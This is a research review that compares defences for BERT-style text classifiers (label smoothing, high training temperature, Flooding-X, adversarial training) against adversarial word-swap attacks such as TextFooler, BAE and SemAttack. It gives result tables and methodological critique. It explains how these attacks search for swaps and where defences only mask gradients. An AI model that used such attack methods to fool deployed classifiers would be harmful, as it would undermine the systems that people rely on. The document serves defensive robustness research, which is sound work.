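Beck and colleagues also found that the strength of the regulariser matters little once it is above zero. On simulated data, the direction of the weights changed abruptly when regularisation began and then stayed nearly constant, while their overall size kept changing. The accuracy of a linear classifier on image features from a trained network similarly jumped and then levelled off. Scaling all the weights of a linear classifier changes the gap and the sensitivity by the same factor, so a larger α should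 add little robustness.

Yang and colleagues, by contrast, found that attacks on BERT became steadily less successful as α rose to 0.45. The results may differ because fine-tuning also changes BERT's internal features, which the linear theory does not cover, or because stronger smoothing interferes more with the attack's search.

Goibert and Dohmatob's image experiments gave uneven results. They used BIM, a repeated gradient attack, on a small network trained on MNIST, allowing changes of up to 0.2 of the pixel range. Accuracy was 11.4% without smoothing, 81.7% with standard smoothing at α = 0.005 and 39.8% at α = 0.4. Against Carlini and Wagner's attack, standard smoothing raised accuracy from 2.6% to at most 5.8%, although the variant called second-best smoothing reached 47.4%.

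Goibert and Dohmatob's results include exceptions to their claim that smoothing was always more robust than ordinary training. Under DeepFool, an attack that looks for the nearest boundary, a classifier of house numbers had 3.1% accuracy without smoothing and 2.0% or less with standard smoothing. They add in a footnote that more iterations of the Carlini and Wagner attack would have broken their models on house numbers and on one set-up with small photographs. If smoothing had moved the boundary well away from the data, it should have made both attacks harder.

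### Tighter clusters of examples

Smoothing also changes how a network represents its inputs. *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (Müller, Kornblith and Hinton, 2019) examines the last hidden layer of image classifiers. It treats the output layer's weight vector for each class as a template. An example gets a high logit for a class when its representation lies close to that class's template. Smoothing favours the same fixed gap between the true class's logit and every other logit, so it draws each example's representation close to its true class's template and keeps it equally far from the others.

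Without smoothing, examples from three classes formed broad clusters when their representations were projected onto a plane. With smoothing at α = 0.1, the clusters were much tighter and sat at the corners of a regular triangle. Accuracy hardly changed. On one set of small photographs, it was 86.8% without smoothing and 86.7% with it.

Later studies found similar patterns. *Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation* (2021) reported tighter clusters and a greater distance between similar classes on the large ImageNet collection. *Label Smoothing++* (2025) reported compact, evenly spaced clusters on pictures of clothing. Equal spacing can matter only when there are at least three classes, so for a film-review classifier, which has two, only the tightness of the clusters could help.

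Tight clusters would make a model more robust if a synonym swap moved a text no further than the ordinary differences between texts of the same class, because the gap would then fall only slightly. But an attacker looks for swaps that move the text further, and the clusters are tightest on training examples. Müller and colleagues observed that one very tight cluster of training images spread towards the centre on validation images, even without an attack.

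A narrower spread within classes also doesn't help if the distance between classes shrinks with it. In *Cross Entropy versus Label Smoothing*, Guo, Ross and colleagues (2024) measured the spread within classes relative to the distance between them. By this measure, smoothing at α = 0.05 made clusters tighter in image classifiers, but very small and very large values of α gave looser clusters.

Guo, Ross and colleagues also analysed a simplified model in which the last-layer representations can take any values. In that model, hard and smoothed targets produce the same arrangement of classes at different scales. If smoothing cuts the logit gap to a quarter, the class weights and the representations each shrink by half. Each example is then half as far from the boundary, but all other distances in the representation space halve too. Any gain in robustness would have to come from how earlier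 layers respond to a changed word, which the simplified model leaves out.

### Word swaps are large jumps

On images, an attacker can take many tiny steps, and the gradient predicts the effect of each one fairly well. In text, replacing "excitement" with "exhilaration" moves the input from one word vector to another with no valid text in between. A model's output can barely change near the original word's vector and still be very different for the substitute. Raina and colleagues note that gradients with respect to text are only a proxy for discrete changes. They also report that adversarial training on word vectors has had limited success, which researchers have attributed to perturbations that do not resemble real attacks.

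Experiments by Shafahi and colleagues show that gradient-based estimates can be wrong when the steps are large. They used their formula to predict the accuracy of adversarially trained image classifiers under attack. On small photographs, with pixel changes of up to 8/255, the formula predicted 55.0% and the measured accuracy was 56.2%. On handwritten digits, with permitted changes almost ten times larger, it predicted 56.7%, but the measured accuracy was about 95%. On text, the formula could also overestimate accuracy, because a large step may do more damage than the gradient suggests.

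The ratio of gap to sensitivity still applies to text if sensitivity means the actual change in the gap after a swap. But the effects of several swaps do not always add up. After an attacker replaces "contrived", replacing "totally" may lower the gap by more or less than it would have before. The table is therefore a simplification, because it assumes that every swap lowers the gap by the same amount.

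A Lipschitz constant limits how much a model's output can change after jumps of any size and any number of word swaps, but it is hard to use in practice. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* explains that computing the exact constant of a neural network is intractable in general, and that estimates are often far too high. To guarantee that a text is safe, the distance over which the constant rules out a changed prediction would also have to exceed the distance between the word vectors of synonyms. Label smoothing does not limit the constant directly but could lower it as a side effect. Robustness would then improve only if the constant fell by more than the gap between class scores did.

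### The case for a high training temperature

Raina and colleagues make the opposite argument for training at a high temperature. They argue that it widens the gaps between logits, which puts each text further from the class boundary in logit space and makes the prediction harder for an attacker to change.

A larger logit gap does not protect a model if the effect of each swap grows by the same factor. If the gap grows from 3 to 30 and each swap reduces it by 12 instead of 1.2, the attacker still needs three swaps. The attacker can also recover the original values by dividing the logits by 10.

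Yet a higher temperature seemed to change more than the scale. After Raina and colleagues corrected for the models' confidence, accuracy under TextFooler was 18.8% for models trained at T = 1 and 26.8% for those trained at T = 200. A change of scale alone should not have left a difference. They suggest that high temperatures may flatten the loss landscape, so that the loss changes less around the trained weights. Researchers have linked this flatness to robustness in image models, but Raina and colleagues leave a rigorous explanation to future work.

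Another possible explanation is that a high temperature changes how much each text influences training. At T = 1, a misclassified text with a gap of −3 has a gradient about 20 times as large as a correctly classified text with a gap of 3. At T = 200, the two gradients are nearly equal, so the model keeps learning from texts it already classifies correctly. Rescaling the gradient, as Raina and colleagues did, keeps the training steps from becoming tiny.

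Label smoothing also gives texts that the model classifies confidently more influence on training. At α = 0.45, the gradient on the correctly classified text is nearly four times as large as with a hard target, but it narrows the gap instead of widening it. Although the two methods have opposite effects on the size of the logits, both could therefore encourage a model to rely on features that many texts share. Attack results alone are not enough to confirm this.

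Yang and colleagues also leave the theory of how label smoothing affects text attacks to future work. A direct test would measure the logit gap on each text and the largest fall in that gap that any permitted set of swaps can cause, then compare the ratio of the two between smoothed and ordinary models.

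## Controlled experiments with label smoothing on in-domain text

None of these theories establishes whether label smoothing protects a text classifier, so it has to be tested by attacking trained models. Most of the evidence comes from Yang and colleagues, who fine-tuned the same models with and without smoothing and attacked both versions. In their in-domain tests, where the training and test texts came from the same dataset, smoothing nearly always lowered the attack success rate, by anywhere from about 0.1 to 57 percentage points.

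### Models, data and attacks

The main victim model was BERT. Yang and colleagues also tested DistilBERT, a smaller model trained to imitate BERT, and ALBERT, a variant that saves memory by reusing the same weights in every layer. They fine-tuned each model for three passes through the training data, with a low starting learning rate of 0.000005. The smoothed versions used α = 0.45 in the main experiments and α = 0.1 in some additional ones.

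MR, SST-2 and Yelp have two classes, SNLI has three, and AG News, a collection of news articles sorted by topic, has four. The training sets range from 8,530 sentences in MR to more than half a million texts each in SNLI and Yelp, with about 67,000 sentences in SST-2 and 120,000 articles in AG News.

Yang and colleagues ran the two black-box attacks, TextFooler and BAE, in TextAttack with its default settings, except that they lowered BAE's required similarity on AG News from 0.93 to 0.7. This makes the attack easier, so BAE's success rates on AG News are not comparable with its rates on other datasets. The white-box attacks were the word-level version of SemAttack and the gradient-based attack by Guo and colleagues, which Yang and colleagues ran only on BERT and not on MR.

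Each test used a random sample of 1,000 texts, or all 872 sentences for SST-2. Yang and colleagues describe the in-domain results as averages over three runs, with a standard deviation below 2%. These runs may not have included retraining, because every SST-2 success rate for BERT and DistilBERT matches a whole number of sentences for a single model. For example, BAE's 57.11% against BERT is 458 out of 802. Averages over three separately trained models would rarely all match whole numbers in this way.

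The SST-2 numbers would make sense if each run attacked the same trained model on a new sample of texts. SST-2 has fewer than 1,000 test sentences, so all three runs would use the same ones and give the same result. In that case, the reported standard deviation leaves out any variation between training runs.

### Attack success with and without smoothing

The table gives the attack success rate in percent, first without smoothing and then with standard smoothing at α = 0.45. Lower rates are better for the defender.

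| Dataset | Attack | BERT | DistilBERT | ALBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | TextFooler | 96.38 → 88.92 | 96.29 → 89.77 | 94.68 → 90.73 |
| SST-2 | BAE | 57.11 → 53.42 | 59.28 → 56.52 | 60.15 → 65.02 |
| SST-2 | SemAttack | 86.41 → 54.05 | 91.68 → 69.69 | – |
| SST-2 | Gradient-based | 98.38 → 82.94 | – | – |
| MR | TextFooler | 92.54 → 92.00 | 94.90 → 95.88 | – |
| MR | BAE | 62.09 → 61.17 | 67.31 → 67.19 | – |
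| MR | SemAttack | 83.18 → 76.34 | 90.16 → 87.77 | – |
| Yelp | TextFooler | 99.32 → 92.90 | 99.45 → 93.36 | – |
| Yelp | BAE | 55.35 → 45.14 | 58.14 → 45.59 | – |
| Yelp | SemAttack | 93.55 → 36.17 | 97.37 → 43.92 | – |
| Yelp | Gradient-based | 99.90 → 87.02 | – | – |
| AG News | TextFooler | 88.26 → 77.47 | 90.11 → 74.52 | 77.66 → 56.72 |
| AG News | BAE | 74.83 → 62.82 | 77.79 → 63.65 | 65.54 → 49.74 |
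| AG News | SemAttack | 52.65 → 30.49 | 52.07 → 34.05 | – |
| AG News | Gradient-based | 98.63 → 68.88 | – | – |
| SNLI | TextFooler | 96.50 → 96.15 | 98.12 → 96.86 | 94.89 → 93.69 |
| SNLI | BAE | 74.95 → 74.82 | 74.08 → 72.91 | 76.91 → 75.86 |
| SNLI | SemAttack | 99.11 → 91.94 | 98.43 → 92.84 | – |
| SNLI | Gradient-based | 96.10 → 86.36 | – | – |

The attack success rate fell in 38 of the 40 comparisons. In one MR example, TextFooler fooled the ordinary DistilBERT by changing "no surprises" to "no surprise", but found no successful edit against the smoothed model.

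The smoothed models were about as accurate as the ordinary ones on unaltered text. Across the 13 pairs of models, accuracy rose with smoothing in five and fell in eight. The largest change was BERT's drop on MR, from 84.4% to 83.7%. Yang and colleagues report that smoothing adds no computation to fine-tuning.

The black-box gains are clearest on AG News, where TextFooler's success rate fell by 11 to 21 points depending on the model. BERT's accuracy under this attack rose from 11.1% to 21.3%. On Yelp it rose from 0.7% to 6.9%, but TextFooler still fooled the smoothed model on 93% of the reviews that the model had classified correctly before the attack.

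On SNLI and MR, smoothing had almost no effect on the black-box attacks. BAE's success rate against BERT on SNLI fell by 0.13 points, or about one text in a sample of 1,000. TextFooler became slightly more successful against DistilBERT on MR. Differences this small could easily come from the choice of test texts.

The other exception is larger. On SST-2, BAE fooled the ordinary ALBERT on 486 sentences and the smoothed one on 526. This difference is about twice the standard error for two samples of this size, so it could be chance, especially among 40 comparisons. The small BAE gains for BERT and DistilBERT on the same dataset could be chance too.

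An independent test by Wang and Lin found a larger gain on MR. Fine-tuning BERT with standard label smoothing raised its accuracy under TextFooler from 3.94% to 13.60%, compared with a rise from 6.3% to 6.7% in the experiment by Yang and colleagues. The two studies agree better on SST-2, where accuracy rose from 6.59% to 12.25% in Wang and Lin's test and from 3.3% to 10.2% in the experiment by Yang and colleagues.

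The difference on MR may come from training. Wang and Lin used at least twice the learning rate and trained for four passes instead of three. With a low learning rate and only 8,530 sentences, an ordinary model may not have widened its logit gaps much, and in that case smoothing, which limits those gaps, would have had little effect. Consistent with this, the ordinary BERT was less confident in its errors under TextFooler on MR (67.9%) than on SST-2 (78.4%). But the difference could also be chance variation between training runs.

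SNLI has 550,000 training pairs, so a shortage of training data cannot easily explain the weak result there. The reason may be the task. A single word often determines whether one sentence follows from another, so an accurate model has to be sensitive to individual words. A review usually contains several clues to its sentiment, so a model that relies on several of them can be less sensitive to each one.

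### The smoothing factor and adversarial smoothing

Yang and colleagues also varied α on SST-2 and AG News, using TextFooler, BAE and SemAttack. The attacks' success rates fell as α increased, but stopped falling above about 0.45. Clean accuracy changed little over the range. If they chose 0.45 from these curves, the main results for SST-2 and AG News may be slightly too favourable, because both use the same attacks and datasets.

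The next table gives attack success rates against BERT for the two smoothing factors and for adversarial smoothing, which Yang and colleagues tested only on AG News and SNLI.

| Dataset | Attack | None | Standard, 0.1 | Standard, 0.45 | Adversarial, 0.1 | Adversarial, 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | TextFooler | 88.26 | 78.39 | 77.47 | 85.27 | 77.74 |
| AG News | BAE | 74.83 | 65.58 | 62.82 | 69.10 | 64.15 |
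| AG News | SemAttack | 52.65 | – | 30.49 | – | 27.13 |
| SNLI | TextFooler | 96.50 | 96.74 | 96.15 | 95.02 | 96.50 |
| SNLI | BAE | 74.95 | 75.10 | 74.82 | 75.96 | 74.87 |
| SNLI | SemAttack | 99.11 | – | 91.94 | – | 91.53 |
| SST-2 | TextFooler | 96.38 | 94.40 | 88.92 | – | – |
| SST-2 | BAE | 57.11 | 55.22 | 53.42 | – | – |
| Yelp | TextFooler | 99.32 | 97.99 | 92.90 | – | – |
| Yelp | BAE | 55.35 | 52.88 | 45.14 | – | – |

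With BERT, label smoothing at α = 0.1 gave about nine-tenths of the protection against TextFooler that α = 0.45 gave on AG News, but only about a quarter on SST-2 and a fifth on Yelp. The number of classes cannot explain this difference, because the same α allows a wider logit gap with four classes, as in AG News, than with two. The pattern also does not hold for every model, as DistilBERT had only about half of its eventual gain on AG News at α = 0.1.

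Beck and colleagues found that, in linear models, the strength of a regulariser matters little once it is above zero. The AG News result for BERT resembles this finding, but the results on SST-2 and Yelp do not. The levelling-off above α = 0.45 suggests that a narrow gap is not enough to protect a model. With two classes, raising α from 0.45 to 0.6 narrows the target gap from 1.24 to 0.85 but brings no further gain.

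Adversarial smoothing at α = 0.45 performed much like standard smoothing at the same α. This fits the levelling-off, because with four classes the same probabilities minimise the loss for adversarial smoothing at α = 0.45 and standard smoothing at α = 0.6. With the stronger smoothing, clean accuracy on SNLI fell slightly, from 89.56% to 88.5%.

The two methods differ more at α = 0.1, although theory gives little reason to expect this. On AG News, adversarial smoothing at 0.1 has the same lowest-loss probabilities as standard smoothing at about 0.13. Yet TextFooler succeeded against 85.27% of texts with adversarial smoothing and 78.39% with standard smoothing. The choice of test texts is unlikely to explain a gap of about seven points. Either the changing target affects how the model learns, or two training runs with almost the same objective can differ by several points. If training runs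 vary this much, many of the black-box gains in the main table are no larger than that variation.

### White-box attacks lose more than black-box attacks

Averaged over the five datasets, label smoothing lowered the success rate against BERT by 5.1 points for TextFooler and 5.4 for BAE, but by 25.2 for SemAttack. The gradient-based attack's success rate fell by 17.0 points on the four datasets where Yang and colleagues used it. They noted that the models gained much more robustness against white-box attacks than against black-box ones.

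On the smoothed Yelp model, the white-box attack SemAttack succeeded on 36.17% of the texts, while the black-box attack TextFooler succeeded on 92.90%. This pattern is odd for a robust model. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can and also has the gradients, so the extra access should never make the attack weaker.

SemAttack failed on 63.83% of the texts and TextFooler on 7.10%. If both attacked the same texts, TextFooler succeeded on at least 89% of those where SemAttack failed, or 56.73% of all texts. The corresponding minimums are 76% of SemAttack's failures on SST-2 and 68% on AG News. Most of the texts on which SemAttack failed therefore have a successful adversarial version.

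SemAttack may still be unable to produce those versions, because the two attacks draw on different candidate words. But SemAttack's candidates fooled the ordinary Yelp model on 93.55% of texts, so a shortage of suitable words is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

The way SemAttack weighs its two goals offers another one. Wang and colleagues have it minimise

size of the shift in the word vectors + c · (true-class logit − highest other logit)

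where c is a constant and the second term stops falling once the wrong class is far enough ahead.

Suppose c is 1 and shifting a word vector by one unit narrows the logit gap by 1.2. The shift adds 1 to the first term and subtracts 1.2 from the second, so the attack makes the shift. If smoothing divides all the logits by four, the same shift still adds 1 but subtracts only 0.3, so the attack leaves the word unchanged. The model is no more robust, because its original gap has also shrunk fourfold. An attacker could offset the smaller logits by raising c to 4, but Yang and colleagues do not mention doing so.

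The gradient-based attack has a similar weakness. When the logits shrink, its reward for a wrong answer shrinks too, but its penalties for unnatural wording and changed meaning stay the same. In tests by Guo and colleagues, a heavier penalty on changed meaning made the edits less aggressive and increased the number of queries needed to fool a model.

Part of the white-box gain could therefore come from smaller logits rather than from robustness, which would resemble the gradient masking that Raina and colleagues describe. Fu and colleagues found a similar pattern in images. Their classifier of small photographs, trained with label smoothing, kept up to 75% accuracy under a repeated gradient attack but could not resist adversarial images made for an ordinarily trained model.

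Guo and colleagues ran a similar transfer test on text. They built adversarial texts against GPT-2 and tried them on an ordinary BERT, whose accuracy on AG News fell from 95.1% to 8.8%. This test uses only BERT's predicted labels, so the size of BERT's logits could not interfere with the search for adversarial texts. Yang and colleagues ran this attack only in its white-box form.

An attacker who can choose between methods will use the strongest one, so the highest success rate is a better guide to a model's robustness than the average. For BERT, these are:

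| Dataset | Highest rate without smoothing | Highest rate at α = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 98.38 (gradient-based) | 88.92 (TextFooler) |
| MR | 92.54 (TextFooler) | 92.00 (TextFooler) |
| Yelp | 99.90 (gradient-based) | 92.90 (TextFooler) |
| AG News | 98.63 (gradient-based) | 77.47 (TextFooler) |
| SNLI | 99.11 (SemAttack) | 96.15 (TextFooler) |

TextFooler is the strongest attack on every smoothed model. By this measure, smoothing lowered the success rate by 21 points on AG News, 9 on SST-2, 7 on Yelp, 3 on SNLI and less than 1 on MR. These figures may overstate the benefit, since an attacker who tries several methods on each text will fool the model on at least as many texts as the best single method does.

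### Confidence on adversarial texts

Yang and colleagues also measured the model's average confidence in its wrong answers on successful adversarial texts. Smoothing lowered this confidence in every comparison. They concluded that smoothing reduces overconfident errors, but smoothing is designed to lower confidence on all texts, including those the model gets right.

One way to allow for this is to measure how far confidence has risen from an even split between the classes (50% on SST-2) towards the training target. Under TextFooler, the ordinary model's confidence of 78.43% is 57% of the way to its target of 100%, and the smoothed model's 63.62% is 50% of the way to its target of 77.5%. The table gives the same calculation for other attacks on BERT.

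| Dataset | Attack | Confidence, ordinary | Confidence, smoothed | Share of range, ordinary | Share of range, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | TextFooler | 78.43 | 63.62 | 57% | 50% |
| SST-2 | BAE | 86.92 | 68.35 | 74% | 67% |
| SST-2 | Gradient-based | 98.75 | 76.35 | 98% | 96% |
| Yelp | TextFooler | 64.85 | 55.36 | 30% | 19% |
| Yelp | Gradient-based | 99.24 | 76.52 | 98% | 96% |
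| AG News | TextFooler | 59.02 | 42.46 | 45% | 42% |
| AG News | Gradient-based | 95.35 | 63.25 | 94% | 93% |
| SNLI | TextFooler | 68.27 | 52.61 | 52% | 53% |
| SNLI | Gradient-based | 59.99 | 37.28 | 40% | 11% |

On this scale, most of the improvement disappears. After a successful gradient-based attack on SST-2, Yelp or AG News, the smoothed model's confidence in the wrong answer is almost as high as its training target for the correct one, so its confidence would give little warning of an attack. The comparison is approximate because a model's actual confidence on clean text can differ from its target.

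SNLI is an exception. Under the gradient-based attack, the smoothed model's confidence was 37.28%, barely above the 33.3% that an even split across three classes would give. The ordinary model's confidence was also much lower than on the other datasets, and Yang and colleagues do not explain why.

The two kinds of attack leave the model with different levels of confidence because they stop at different points. TextFooler stops as soon as a swap flips the label, which usually leaves the text close to the decision boundary. The attack by Guo and colleagues aims for a wrong class to lead by 3, 5 or 10 logits. A two-class model trained to a logit gap of 1.24 will rarely reach even the smallest margin, so the attack keeps raising the model's confidence as far as it can.

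Yang and colleagues also grouped texts by the model's confidence before the attack, but this analysis has the same problem of scale. Among high-confidence texts, attackers usually had to change a larger share of the words to fool a smoothed model, and BAE succeeded much less often on Yelp. But a confidence of 75% is near the target for a smoothed two-class model, while in an ordinary model it is a sign of doubt. Texts in the same confidence group can therefore be easy for one model and hard for the other. It would be fairer to attack both models on the same texts, or to match texts by their rank in each model's confidence.

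## Benchmarks that compare output regularisers with other defences

Yang and colleagues compared smoothed models only with undefended ones, so their results cannot show whether another defence would have protected the same models better. Wang and Lin tested eight defences against the same attacks. Label smoothing beat adversarial training on film reviews but had no clear lead on tasks that involve comparing two sentences. Training at a high temperature seemed to beat all the other defences by a wide margin, but the benchmark did not correct for the overconfidence that this training causes.

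### How Wang and Lin set up the comparison

They fine-tuned BERT, its later variants RoBERTa and DeBERTa, and BGE-M3, a text-embedding model about five times the size of BERT. Three of the defences are forms of adversarial training on word vectors. PGD shifts the vectors in five small gradient steps that raise the loss, keeps the total shift within a fixed size, and trains the model on the shifted vectors. FreeLB and TAVAT are variants that need less computation. The other five defences are Flooding-X, standard label smoothing, adversarial label smoothing, the fixed training temperature of 10 (TTSO) and its entropy-based variant (TTSO++).

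Four of the six datasets have two classes. SST-2 and MR contain film reviews, MRPC contains sentence pairs labelled by whether they mean the same thing, and SciTail contains pairs labelled by whether one sentence follows from the other. The other two, SIQA and CSQA, are multiple-choice tests of commonsense reasoning. Wang and Lin ran TextFooler and TextBugger on the first four datasets. They ran only TextFooler on the commonsense tests, and only against RoBERTa. Their version of SST-2 has 6,920 training sentences, about a tenth as many as the version Yang and colleagues used.

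The tuning may have favoured smoothing. Wang and Lin searched for the best α between 0.1 and 0.5 but left adversarial training at a software library's default settings. In *Exploring Robust Overfitting for Pre-trained Language Models*, Zhu and Rao (2023) recount an earlier benchmark in which adversarial training could become stronger with more gradient steps and no limit on the size of the perturbation.

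The table gives BERT's accuracy under TextFooler in percent. Higher is better.

| Defence | SST-2 | MR | MRPC | SciTail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.59 | 3.94 | 2.32 | 44.45 |
| PGD | 8.73 | 12.85 | 9.86 | 50.19 |
| FreeLB | 8.57 | 6.66 | 11.48 | 47.04 |
| TAVAT | 10.71 | 8.26 | 8.70 | 52.21 |
| Flooding-X | 11.64 | 5.44 | 7.48 | 49.62 |
| Standard smoothing | 12.25 | 13.60 | 6.32 | 48.02 |
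| Adversarial smoothing | 15.54 | 11.07 | 5.97 | 50.80 |
| TTSO | 41.63 | 35.27 | 41.62 | 52.02 |
| TTSO++ | 43.27 | 38.09 | 42.49 | 54.47 |

### Where label smoothing helps

On the two film-review datasets, SST-2 and MR, standard label smoothing beat all three forms of adversarial training in all 16 tests, which covered every model and both attacks. Depending on the model, it raised accuracy under TextFooler by 4 to 14 points on SST-2 and by 8 to 14 points on MR. The gains under TextBugger were usually larger. TextBugger misspells words as well as replacing them, so the benefit is not limited to synonym swaps. Accuracy on clean text hardly changed.

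The comparison between the two kinds of smoothing is less informative. With RoBERTa on SST-2, accuracy under TextFooler was 11.64% with standard smoothing and 23.50% with adversarial smoothing. With DeBERTa, standard smoothing did better, at 22.24% against 15.76%. On two-class data, the methods differ mainly in how strongly they smooth, so either the search selected very different values of α, which Wang and Lin do not report, or accuracy varies by many points between training runs, and they mention no repeated runs.

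*Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) suggests that such variation is substantial. It retested several of the same defences on BERT, though Wang and Lin worked on both papers, so this is not an independent check. On SST-2 under TextFooler, accuracy with adversarial smoothing rose from 15.54% in the first benchmark to 18.07% in the later paper. Accuracy with PGD rose from 8.73% to 12.63%, while accuracy with Flooding-X fell from 11.64% to 4.12%. Differences of a few points between defences in the first benchmark are therefore weak evidence for a ranking.

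The second set of experiments also covers more kinds of text, including customer reviews (CR), sentences labelled as subjective or objective (SUBJ), and sentence pairs labelled by whether one follows from the other (SICK). These are the figures for BERT under TextFooler:

| Dataset | None | PGD | Flooding-X | Adversarial smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 6.32 | 12.63 | 4.12 | 18.07 |
| MR | 5.35 | 11.35 | 3.47 | 15.38 |
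| CR | 3.99 | 14.63 | 3.19 | 10.11 |
| SUBJ | 25.30 | 46.90 | 24.20 | 38.60 |
| SICK | 20.81 | 37.18 | 24.75 | 29.17 |
| MRPC | 2.32 | 9.86 | 5.04 | 4.06 |

Adversarial smoothing improved on the undefended model in every comparison, but it beat PGD adversarial training only on film reviews. PGD did better on customer reviews, even though that task is also to classify reviews as positive or negative. Only two closely related datasets therefore support the claim that smoothing outperforms adversarial training.

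### Where it does little

In the first benchmark, standard label smoothing raised accuracy under TextFooler on MRPC by 0.5 to 5.6 points, depending on the model, but accuracy never reached 10%. On SciTail it added 1.6 to 3.6 points, and TAVAT did better with all four models. These small gains are consistent with the weak black-box results on SNLI, another sentence-pair task in which a single word can decide the answer.

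Smoothing made almost no difference on the commonsense tests. On SIQA, RoBERTa's accuracy under TextFooler rose from 57.98% to 59.77% with either standard or adversarial smoothing. On CSQA, it rose from 48.24% to 48.48% with standard smoothing and fell to 46.76% with adversarial smoothing.

But even without a defence, TextFooler fooled the model on only about 19% of the questions it had answered correctly. The attack made an average of 16 queries on SIQA and 12 on CSQA, compared with 89 for RoBERTa on SST-2, which suggests that it had few words it could change. Neither SIQA nor CSQA has a public test set, so these results come from the validation questions, which Wang and Lin also used to choose the learning rate.

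### The lead of high training temperature

TTSO's accuracy of 41.63% on SST-2 is more than three times that of standard smoothing. A high training temperature leaves the finished model more overconfident, although Wang and Lin say TTSO counteracts the illusion of robustness by making the model better calibrated. They describe no correction of the model's confidence before the attacks, which they ran at default settings.

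The query counts give some reason to suspect that TTSO works partly by obscuring which words matter to the model's prediction. Against BERT on SST-2, TextBugger averaged 41 queries without a defence, 45 with standard smoothing and 96 with TTSO. Standard smoothing gained 11 points under this attack with only a few more queries, whereas TTSO gained a further 12 points and more than doubled the count. An attack that cannot identify the important words would waste queries in this way, though a model that is truly harder to fool also requires more of them.

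TTSO's lead also varies by task. For BERT on SciTail, TTSO and TAVAT performed equally well under TextFooler, but TTSO did much better under TextBugger. On SIQA and CSQA, TTSO added only about one point to the undefended model's accuracy under attack. Until someone repeats the benchmark with the confidence corrected, its figures for TTSO and TTSO++ are best treated as upper limits and cannot establish that a high training temperature protects better than smoothing.

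TTSO++ beat TTSO in all 18 comparisons under TextFooler, by 0.2 to 4 points. Wang and Lin attribute this to adjusting the temperature for each text. Such a consistent gain is unlikely to be due to chance, but the adjustment is tiny. If the training gradient passes through the entropy term, that term would act as an additional regulariser, and this effect might matter more than the temperature adjustment.

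### An early failure with defensive distillation

Defensive distillation also trains a classifier at a high temperature and then resets it to 1, but it gave almost no protection when Soll and colleagues tested it on text in 2019. The models they attacked were small convolutional networks, which detect short runs of words, and were trained on 16,000 news articles or 4,000 Amazon film reviews.

The attack worked through the words in order of their gradients. It deleted adverbs and inserted or replaced other words, drawing on synonyms, common typing errors and words found in only one class. With distillation at temperatures from 10 to 40, it succeeded on 96% to 98% of texts, compared with about 98% without distillation. The attack needed more changes when distillation was used. On film reviews, the average rose from 14.8 to between 17.3 and 19.3, although half of the successful attacks needed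 no more than four.

Distillation was not free either. Clean accuracy on film reviews fell from 88.5% to between 78.0% and 82.5%.

Soll and colleagues suggest that distillation failed because the attack uses gradients only to rank words. Even if distillation made every gradient a thousand times smaller, the ranking would not change. An attack that adds the gradient to the input, as many image attacks do, would be affected much more. They also ran a test that does not depend on the distilled network's gradients, in which they gave other networks adversarial texts made for an undistilled one. On news, these texts fooled distilled networks 32% to 34% of the time and an ordinary retrained network 37% of the time, so distillation again helped little.

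The attack was more permissive than TextFooler, which partly explains its high success rate. In one example, it inserted the name of the oil company Yukos into a basketball report, which changed the predicted topic from sports to world news. Such crude edits would defeat many defences, so the result is stronger evidence against distillation than against output regularisers in general.

### The dispute over Flooding-X

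Flooding keeps the average training loss near a chosen level b. In *Flooding-X*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2022) were the first to report large gains from it against text attacks. They found that a slight change in b could make a large difference to robustness, so their version sets b to the training loss at the point where the model is about to overfit.

They find that point by comparing the gradients of different batches. A training step on one batch also helps the others when their gradients point in similar directions, but it undoes some of what the model learned from them when the gradients conflict. Liu and colleagues treat this conflict as overfitting. They define the onset of overfitting as the point where agreement between gradients turns from positive to negative, but contradict this when discussing their results, where they place the onset at the change from negative to positive.

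They also offer a theoretical reason for the gains. Near the flood level, a step that lowers the loss alternates with one that raises it. The two nearly cancel, and what remains is approximately

θ_new = θ_old − (ε²/2) · ∇‖g‖²

where θ stands for the model's weights, ε is the learning rate and g is the gradient of the loss. Each pair of steps therefore makes the gradient slightly smaller, and the weights drift towards a region where the loss is flat. This flatness concerns small changes to the weights, whereas an attacker changes the words. Liu and colleagues also found that adding random noise to the word vectors changed the loss less in a flooded model, but an attacker chooses the most damaging change, not a random one.

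In the Flooding-X paper's experiments, the method raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler attack from 10.8% to 34.9% on SST-2 and from 20.5% to 42.4% on AG News. PGD reached 16.6% on SST-2. Ordinary Flooding, with the flood level b chosen by search, reached 26.4% on SST-2 and 38.8% on AG News.

Zhu and Rao could not reproduce the gains from flooding. They trained BERT on SST-2 at three fixed flood levels and measured accuracy under TextFooler of 4.93%, 7.49% and 4.13%, compared with 7.00% without flooding. They concluded that flooding alone does not make a model more robust. They did not use the automatic rule for choosing the flood level, but this is unlikely to fully explain the difference, because Liu and colleagues had reported large gains without it.

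Zhu and Rao found flooding useful in combination with adversarial training, where models tend to memorise the perturbed training examples. Flooding stopped the loss on perturbed test examples from rising during training. Its benefit against TextFooler was mixed. On SST-2, it raised FreeLB's score from 8.94% to 11.93% but lowered TAVAT's from 14.56% to 11.24%.

Wang and Lin's results are also mostly negative. They write that Flooding-X consistently underperforms, although it beat all three forms of adversarial training with BERT on SST-2 under TextFooler. It trailed all three under TextBugger. With the other three models on SST-2, it did worse than no defence under both attacks. In later tests by Wang, Xiao and colleagues, it did worse than no defence with BERT too.

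Training length may account for part of the disagreement. Liu and colleagues trained for ten passes through about 67,000 texts, and the flooded model's robustness rose steeply only from the seventh pass. Wang and Lin trained for four passes through 6,920 texts, so their model processed about one twenty-fourth as many examples. Flooding does nothing until the loss falls to b, which may happen late or not at all in a short run. But Zhu and Rao used the larger version of SST-2 and still found no gain. Two separate teams could not reproduce the original result, so it is not a sound basis for choosing Flooding-X as a defence.

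### What the defences cost to train

The case for output regularisers rests partly on price. Wang and Lin timed RoBERTa's training on three datasets and divided by the time for ordinary fine-tuning:

| Defence | SST-2 | MRPC | SIQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 6.3 | 10.2 | 4.1 |
| TAVAT | 4.2 | 3.9 | 2.6 |
| FreeLB | 2.6 | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| Flooding-X | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Standard smoothing | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
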